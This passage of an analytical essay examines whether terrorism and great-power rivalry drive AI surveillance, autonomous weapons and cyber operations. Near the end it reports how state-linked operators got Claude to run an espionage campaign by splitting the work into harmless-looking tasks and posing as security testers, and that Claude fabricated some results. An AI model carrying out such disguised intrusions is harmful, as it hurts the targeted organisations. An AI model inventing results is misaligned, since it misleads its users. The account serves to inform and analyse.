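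The study compared each prefecture with itself over time and removed changes common to the whole country, so the result cannot be explained by some cities always having both more protests and more purchases. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 events) was followed by an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in contracts (about 0.7 contracts). The average prefecture signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it.

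Something else, such as a local slump, might still have caused both the protests and the purchases. Because weather affects whether people go out to protest, Beraja and colleagues used local weather to predict local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and measured the effect of only the predicted unrest. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. But this method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the lower figure is safer to use.

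The purchases also seem to have reduced protest. Weather that normally favoured protest had about a quarter less effect where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. The effect fell by about half where they had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because someone or something has to recognise the faces.

Control of dissent is therefore a separate motive, and police act on it even when there has been no terrorist attack. The study doesn't show that this motive matters more than terrorism, because it didn't measure terrorism. Its main estimates also leave out provincial contracts, which make up almost 40 per cent of security contracts in Xinjiang, where the two motives are hardest to separate. Because the study controls for nationwide changes, it explains why some prefectures bought more at certain times, but not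 why police across China were buying facial recognition at all.

### An exception written in advance

The European Union tried to set limits on police use of AI surveillance before an attack could pressure it to act. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use these tools to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to look for suspects in a list of serious crimes, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack.

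The threat of a terrorist attack must be "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", so it need not be imminent, and a government that has raised its national alert level could argue that an attack is always foreseeable. But under the act, a member state must first pass its own law to allow such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it.

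The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on them. The act also exempts national security altogether, so it does not bind an intelligence service that uses the same cameras. Its rules for searching recorded footage are looser than those for watching live.

An exception agreed in calm conditions probably leaves more protection than a law passed 45 days after a terrorist attack. But police forces that want to use the exception must buy and install the equipment in advance. Once the cameras and software are in place, a legislature can widen their use by changing a few words of the law. So terrorism affects adoption in Europe even where no attack has occurred.

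### When analysts are no longer scarce

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Few governments could afford anything similar. Schneier argues that AI can now do much of the reading and listening that agencies never had enough staff to do. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

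The software still needs data, and *The Upstream Blind Spot*, a paper on the spyware Pegasus, argues that assessments of AI overlook the systems that collect it, such as spyware that infects a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The United States already has large collections of data that its agencies could analyse with AI. More than two dozen advocacy groups warned of this danger in a November letter about Section 702, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

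Cheaper analysis is of limited use against terrorism because terrorists are so rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that software flags 99 per cent of them along with one in a thousand innocent people. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a plotter. Spending an hour checking each person would occupy about 170 analysts for a year. A language model could do the first check much faster, but only if the data contained something that distinguished plotters from everyone else.

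Now suppose that the government uses equally accurate software to find 3 million people who are likely to join a protest. It flags 2.97 million of them and again about 300,000 others, so about nine out of ten flags are correct. The numbers are invented, but the results differ because likely protesters are far more common than terrorists, so a tool that a government buys to find terrorists may work far better on its critics.

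AI would not have saved the American telephone programmes either, because a shortage of analysts hurt them less than having records that contained little the FBI didn't already know. AI helps most where agencies already hold informative data that nobody has time to read, such as the messages collected under Section 702. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument for preventive surveillance on the possibility that a single person could one day destroy a city, rather than on the threat from today's terrorists.

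### Three checks on terrorism as a driver

In the United States, the timing is consistent with terrorism driving the adoption of mass surveillance. The Patriot Act, the bulk collection of telephone records and the wiretapping later authorized under Section 702 all began within weeks of the 2001 attacks, and Congress had previously refused some of these powers. Without the attacks, these measures would probably have come later or been narrower. The timing fits less well in Xinjiang, where the cameras were installed before the attacks of 2013 and 2014 and the harshest measures came years after them.

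Terrorism is a weaker explanation when places are compared. Police in the average Chinese prefecture signed more than one facial-recognition contract a quarter, yet very few prefectures had suffered a terrorist attack. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance, including Japan and Singapore, where terrorism is rare. Wealth, what vendors offer and how much control a government wants over its citizens are more likely explanations for this spread.

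Much of the adoption would also have happened for other reasons. Mother Jones counts about 120,000 cameras from the company Flock on American roads, and local police use them mostly for ordinary crime, such as finding stolen cars. In November 2026 voters in several cities decided to remove them or to require public approval for new ones. Voters can evidently refuse surveillance aimed at ordinary crime, but they have rarely had the chance to vote on a programme that officials justify by terrorism, partly because such programmes tend to be secret.

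Terrorism therefore drives the expansion of legal powers more than the adoption of the technology. It explains when the American programmes began and why Europe's ban has the exception it does. Police forces would have bought facial recognition even without terrorism, and governments that fear their own citizens would still have had enough reason to use it on them.

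## Does great-power rivalry bring autonomous weapons into use?

Great-power rivalry explains much of the planning and spending on autonomous weapons, but less of their use. The best-documented uses of AI in combat come from Ukraine and Gaza, where armies adopted it to solve problems in wars they were already fighting.

### How speed could force a government's hand

A state that arms for its own protection can make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, even if nobody wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, two governments may both want a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves every attack. Suppose one learns that its rival's software can find and strike a target in two seconds, while its own crews need twenty. Because its crews may be killed before they can decide, the government lets its machines fire without approval and regards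 this as self-defence. The rival sees only that it now has less time to react, and does the same.

A warship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile flying just above the waves, so navies have long used guns that detect missiles and fire at them automatically while a sailor watches and can stop them. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons of this kind when Scharre wrote *Army of None*.

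Speed is a weaker reason to remove people from firing decisions when adding operators would give them enough time. Suppose 60 attack drones approach a base at 150 kilometres an hour, and its radar detects them 10 kilometres away. They will arrive in four minutes. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 24, so 36 drones get through even if every shot hits. But three operators could approve all 60 shots in time, and so could one who approved firing at the whole group. Extra operators would not help against a missile that covers the same distance in ten seconds, because approving a single shot would take all of that time.

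Many attacks are not urgent. If an army has watched a building for a week, a few more minutes of checking makes little difference. Speed then matters only if the army wants to attack many targets. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. An army that skips these checks does so to save staff rather than out of fear of a faster enemy.

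### Why commanders hold back

Commanders have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that picks its targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The weapon may attack friendly troops or start a fight the commander was trying to avoid.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery, which predates today's advanced AI, classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had seconds to decide, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery killed an American pilot. Both batteries had human operators, but a human in the loop offers little protection without the time or information to question the machine.

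Scharre worries more about what happens when two rivals' machines react to each other. In May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent in minutes, before they largely recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but nobody can halt a battle between two armies' software. The armies also can't test for the problem beforehand, because neither will share its code with the other.

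Self-interest therefore produces some restraint without a treaty. That restraint weakens as the weapons become more reliable, and it is already weak where they are unlikely to hit their own side. A cheap drone that goes astray over land held only by the enemy does its owner little harm.

### What armed forces had adopted by late 2026

American policy reflects both pressures. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed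 vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt.

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. One of the strategy's main projects is to build AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

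On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants to test these systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. But the command is not expected to exist for about a year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

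China's plans are at least as ambitious. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020 and found that it was buying AI for intelligence analysis, maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included many uncrewed aircraft and vehicles. Neither the contracts nor the parade shows whether China's weapons choose targets unaided.

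In Ukraine, both sides use software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot picks a target on a screen, and the software locks on to its image and keeps the drone on course even if a jammer cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Commanders would want the software even if the true gain were half that. But a person still selects the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons as defined here.

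Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Manufacturers told the outlet they expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, while a person continues to decide on strikes. Armed drones that can strike targets independently are already deployed in some conflict zones, though not widely, according to activists in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

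It is hard to confirm whether any such drone has chosen its own target in combat, because the wreckage would look the same if a pilot had steered it. In 2021 a panel of UN experts described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya as programmed to attack without a data link. The panel hadn't established that the drones chose or killed anyone, though many newspapers treated the case as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

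In Gaza the main question is how carefully people checked the software's suggestions. The Israeli military has confirmed using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to recommend targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts examined every target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, a person formally made the decision but did little more than confirm the software's output.

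The United States also used AI in its war with Iran. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, says that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets there on the first day. It attributes tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran to Israeli and American AI targeting systems. Those figures don't show how many targets the software proposed, or what would have happened without it.

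### Rivalry or battlefield need?

Fear of a faster rival explains little of this combat use. Hamas had no AI targeting system that could outpace Israel's. According to Abraham, Israel had too few analysts to produce as many targets as its commanders wanted.

Jamming was the immediate cause of the move to autonomous drones in Ukraine. Armies needed drones that jamming could not stop, and autonomy through on-board software was only one way to get them. Fibre-optic cable was another. From 2024 Russian and then Ukrainian units flew large numbers of drones that unwound a thin cable behind them, which a jammer can't affect and which leaves the pilot in full control. But cable adds weight and limits range, and each drone still needs a pilot, which gives an army short of pilots a further reason to prefer software.

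Rivalry matters more in Washington and Beijing. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. She said the aim was to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The United States wasn't at war with China, and no American unit was losing drones to Chinese jammers. Without the rivalry, the programme would probably have come later or been smaller.

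The two explanations also work together. A war can show which weapons are effective, and rivalry can then lead countries outside the war to buy them. Hegseth cited Ukraine when he announced the new command, and American planners have good reason to expect jamming in a war over Taiwan. Cost matters as well. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes a growing view in the Pentagon that its reliance on very expensive weapons is unsustainable. It also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. That figure covers all drones, most of which a person steers, so it is better evidence for buying cheap drones than for making them autonomous.

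### Why rivals adopt at different speeds

Rivalry alone is not enough to bring autonomous weapons into use, because countries facing the same threat adopt them at different paces. The US Replicator program had fielded hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, not the thousands planned, while Ukraine, with a far smaller budget, changed its drones every few months.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Money alone doesn't solve the second problem. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, for instance, but its navy long treated their aircraft mainly as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as the main striking force. Horowitz expected organisations to adapt more easily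 if they spend more on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have had less time to develop fixed routines.

Drones with guidance software are cheap, so on Horowitz's theory organisation should account for most of the difference in adoption between countries. Hegseth's diagnosis fits, because he blamed a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. His remedies are also organisational, including new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare and a plan to bring engineers and front-line units together. But the theory can't fully separate capacity from need. Ukraine's army became good at experimenting partly because it would have lost ground if it hadn't.

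Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which affect almost every industry. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. Spreading it requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular jobs, as well as a few brilliant researchers. In a 2023 article with Allan Dafoe, he made a similar argument about armed forces. Electricity changed war in many ways, including communications and weapons production, but this took decades.

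The two theories predict different speeds of adoption for different uses. Guidance software for a small drone is a narrow product that an army can buy and train soldiers to use quickly, so it should spread fast, even to poor countries. Using AI throughout an army's intelligence, logistics and planning should take much longer. Ding has also found that China is weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, which would slow the Chinese military's adoption of AI if its suppliers have the same difficulty.

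Both theories weaken the claim that a short delay would be disastrous. If an army needs years to absorb AI, it loses little by getting a particular model six months after its rival. But the war in Ukraine shows that a few months can matter a great deal when an army is already fighting, the product has a narrow use, and the enemy is adapting too.

### Four years of votes

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on these weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes later.

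| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 November: 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | For |
| 2024 | 5 November: 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | For |
| 2025 | 6 November: 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Against |
| 2026 | 29 October: 163, 5, 9 | Vote follows the committee's | Against |

Small changes in these totals mean little. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 to five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voting yes in the full Assembly. The United States' switch to voting no in 2025 matters more. It joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi, while China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

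The request has also become stronger. The 2025 resolution asked states to finish preparing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called on them to move on to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

While the United States was voting yes in New York, it also supported a weaker measure, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states say they will test military AI, review its legality, train its users and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration has no legal force and prohibits no weapon. Following it takes little restraint,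 since a careful army would do most of these things for its own benefit.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Negotiations on binding rules would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that contains the protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003, on unexploded munitions.

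Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be binding. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. This requirement was the provision most relevant to how armies already use AI.

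In October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, to produce a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed negotiations when the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. A "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still included a commitment for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

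The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a treaty remained possible. A treaty is technically still possible, but any state that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also reject a protocol in 2028.

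Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold, of the advocacy group Lex International, blames both Russia and the United States. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept. But the United States didn't want binding rules either. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3, both summarising The Guardian, also list Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. They also say that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, so the position of Britain, France and Germany is unclear.

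China expressed support for a protocol or readiness to accept one, but this may restrict it little. In 2018 China proposed a definition under which a weapon counts as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on it and still build drones that choose their own targets.

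Supporters of a treaty can negotiate outside the consensus system, as campaigners did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. A majority could then write a strong text, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out, and their neighbours might later withdraw, as Russia's neighbours did from the landmine treaty.

### Nuclear promises and conventional ones

The same governments have been much more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

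Even this promise is narrow. The statement in Lima doesn't clearly rule out a president keeping sole authority to launch while relying on AI to judge whether an attack is under way. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which include much more than the final decision. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

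Donald Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more broadly, and in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures do not limit any weapons, though a warning channel could stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

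Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days before the Geneva conference ended. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. But in the same interview he also described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. That rule would allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets once a general had approved the offensive.

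China's state news agency, Xinhua, didn't confirm either version. In its account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The American delegation in Geneva mentioned the Shenzhen discussion but wouldn't accept a binding treaty.

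States make nuclear promises more readily than promises about autonomous weapons, probably because nuclear promises require them to give up less. Verification can't explain the difference, because a rival has no reliable way to check either kind of promise.

A great power loses little by leaving decisions on nuclear use to humans, at least if it has missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack, because it can wait and still retaliate. Leaders also want to keep the decision for themselves, and an automatic launch by mistake could destroy the country that built the system. A government would therefore want to keep a person in charge even if its rival did not. This resembles a stag hunt, or a situation where cooperation is even easier, since neither side gains by automating alone. A promise to keep a human in charge hardly counts as restraint under the definition used here, because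 the state is giving up something it has little reason to want.

Fear of a surprise attack can change that calculation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an American strike killed its leaders before they could order a launch. Western writers nicknamed it the Dead Hand. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the high command. But by most accounts, the Soviet Union still left the final decision to launch to officers in a bunker.

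Conventional targeting involves thousands of smaller decisions, and a mistake in one of them rarely threatens the state that made it. An army that insists on careful human checks may need more analysts, strike fewer targets and lose more drones to jamming. It would have to accept these disadvantages every day of a war without knowing whether its enemy was doing the same. A rule that required human approval for attacks on people, but allowed more autonomy against tanks or missiles, would disadvantage an army less than a general ban on autonomy. But tanks usually have people inside, and armies would still have to trust software to tell a soldier on foot from a vehicle.

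## Are cyber operations a use that nobody gives up?

As far as outsiders can tell, no state able to hack into its rivals' computers has stopped doing so, which makes cyber operations the strongest case for the inevitability argument. The argument is weaker for some kinds of hacking, because states have sometimes agreed to leave certain targets alone, and one such agreement seems to have worked for a while.

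### Why the argument is strongest here

No treaty generally forbids spying in peacetime. A government that hacks a foreign ministry breaks the other country's laws, but it usually doesn't break any promise of its own. It has little reason to make such a promise, because the information is useful and a good break-in stays secret. Rivals could hardly check the promise either, because attackers and defenders use much the same tools. That is part of the reason cyber weapons fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

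Working out who carried out an attack takes time. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, explains that investigators never find a "smoking gun". They compare an intruder's tools, working hours, language settings and choice of victims with those in earlier break-ins, and an intruder can plant false clues. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Seven governments jointly blamed Russia eight months later, in February 2018, according to *A New Old Threat* (Segal and Laskai, 2018), a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

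Heavy penalties could make up for slow or uncertain attribution, but penalties for hacking are usually light. American prosecutors often charge foreign hackers, but these hackers will probably never stand trial unless they travel to a country that would extradite them.

A long campaign is easier to attribute than a single attack. FireEye could link 262 break-ins to 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, because the groups kept reusing their methods. A government that steals from hundreds of companies will be caught some of the time, so a limit on that kind of theft is easier to monitor than a ban on single surprise attacks.

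### The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi

By 2013 American officials were complaining publicly that Chinese hackers stole companies' trade secrets. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such theft. President Barack Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking in April 2015, and that summer the press reported that he was ready to use them against Chinese companies and officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington, so Xi sent a senior official to negotiate.

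On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and set up twice-yearly talks to review the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

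The agreement allowed spying for national security, which the Obama administration expected every state to do. Obama also said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so on his account only China was giving anything up. The two kinds of spying were hard to tell apart. A company that makes navigation equipment, for example, may sell it to both airlines and air forces. FireEye saw intruders collect files on such technology, but without knowing where the files went, it could not tell whether the spying was for national security or commercial gain.

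FireEye's monthly counts of active intrusions fell steeply. An intrusion that lasts several months can be counted in each of them. Segal and Laskai give the 2013 figure, and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the others.

| Month | Active intrusions by suspected China-based groups |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015, two months before the agreement | 40 |
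| May 2016, eight months after it | Fewer than 5 |

Nearly half of the fall from the 2014 figure had therefore happened by July 2015. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several influences. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and stopping officers from using state resources for private gain, while security companies kept exposing Chinese groups. American pressure may still have contributed to the decline, which began in mid-2014, soon after the Justice Department charged the five officers.

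The counts are also limited evidence of compliance. FireEye could see only some victims' networks, and more skilful hackers would have been harder to spot. It counted break-ins, whereas the agreement forbade a particular kind of theft. In the nine months after the agreement, thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, but FireEye saw no data leave the network in several of these cases.

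In June 2016 security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But in November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. Several security companies reported new attacks over the following year. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He added that attacks had still dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported.

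China had made similar promises to other countries, including Australia and Germany, but researchers in Australia, the United States and Germany found in 2018 that it wasn't keeping them (The Strategist, *Hacking for ca$h*, 2018). Chinese hackers also moved from sending deceptive e-mails in bulk to longer, more targeted operations, according to MERICS's *Here to stay*. In 2021 NATO and the European Union were among those that blamed groups linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft's e-mail servers.

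Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop. It was already moving espionage from easily detected military units to more skilful civilian ones, and could present the resulting lull as a concession. Or China may have kept the agreement while it was worth keeping, and lost interest when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

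The second explanation fits how deterrence works, since a threat of sanctions is effective only if a country can avoid them by complying. If China expected to lose 2 points to tariffs and restrictions whether it hacked or not, those measures no longer gave it a reason to stop. Under the first explanation, China showed little restraint and mainly hid its hacking better. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because both predict fewer visible break-ins in 2016 and more by 2018.

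### Power stations and hospitals

In 2015 the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), with experts from 20 governments including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave online. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly support an operation that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", such as power grids and water supplies, or stops it from serving the public. The group described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and the General Assembly then called on states to be guided by them.

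This norm adds little to existing law, because it covers only operations that already break a state's international obligations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* points out that each state also has its own list of what counts as critical infrastructure. The norm forbids damaging or disrupting that infrastructure, but does not cover breaking into its systems and waiting there.

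Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, five months after the experts finished their work. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to energy, water, transport and communications systems in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt those systems in a crisis. China denied it. If the agencies were right, the hackers were preparing to do what the norm forbids but hadn't yet clearly broken it.

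Still, no great power is known to have blacked out another's cities by hacking. As with gas, fear of reprisal probably explains this better than the norm does, since Russia apparently attacked Ukraine's grid but not America's. A government may also want to save its access to a rival's grid for a war, because the victim will remove the intruder after a blackout.

The UN's permanent forum on these questions, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in July 2026. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) reports that the European Union asked for practical work on the existing norms, including protection of critical infrastructure and the effects of AI. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAIIS.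 Four months later, in Geneva, Russia was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. A binding cyber treaty would also need a way to identify violators, which is the weakest point of the voluntary norms.

The forum's working groups are scheduled to hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026 (Global Partners Digital, 2026). Meyer (2026) argues in *Global Cyber Security* that new technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the whole effort to agree on norms.

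### A spying campaign run largely by AI

States have begun to delegate hacking to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own. The best-documented case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

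The operators chose the targets and divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in, and decided which data to take.

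Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but the share depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude did well over 90 per cent of that work, but the person made the most important decision. Claude also fabricated some results, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

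Several outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the servers involved, that other companies could have used to check its account or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also gave no public evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state. And it had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells the model and promotes the idea that defenders need such models.

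Even on a sceptical reading, an intelligence operation used a commercial model for much of its routine work. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools for ordinary espionage, and AI mainly let a few people pursue many targets at once. According to Amodei, US national security agencies also use Claude for cyber operations.

Anthropic closed the group's accounts over about ten days, but the operators could try again under other names or with another company's model.

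### How fast the capability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their progress by giving them hacking exercises and estimating how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, the length grows to about 2.8 times its starting value at the slower rate and almost six times at the faster one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, adds that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend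 or a single jump.

This evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI timed real people on just over a third of all its exercises and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. But it limits how much text a model can process on each task, so the results understate what a model could do with more computing time.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed an attack on one network in six of ten attempts and on a harder one in three of ten, which no model had managed before. But these networks were small and had no active defences, and the model started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-defended ministry.

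OpenAI's tests of its model Astra narrow that gap. The company's experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, on software that no security team was watching.

### Who may use the strongest models

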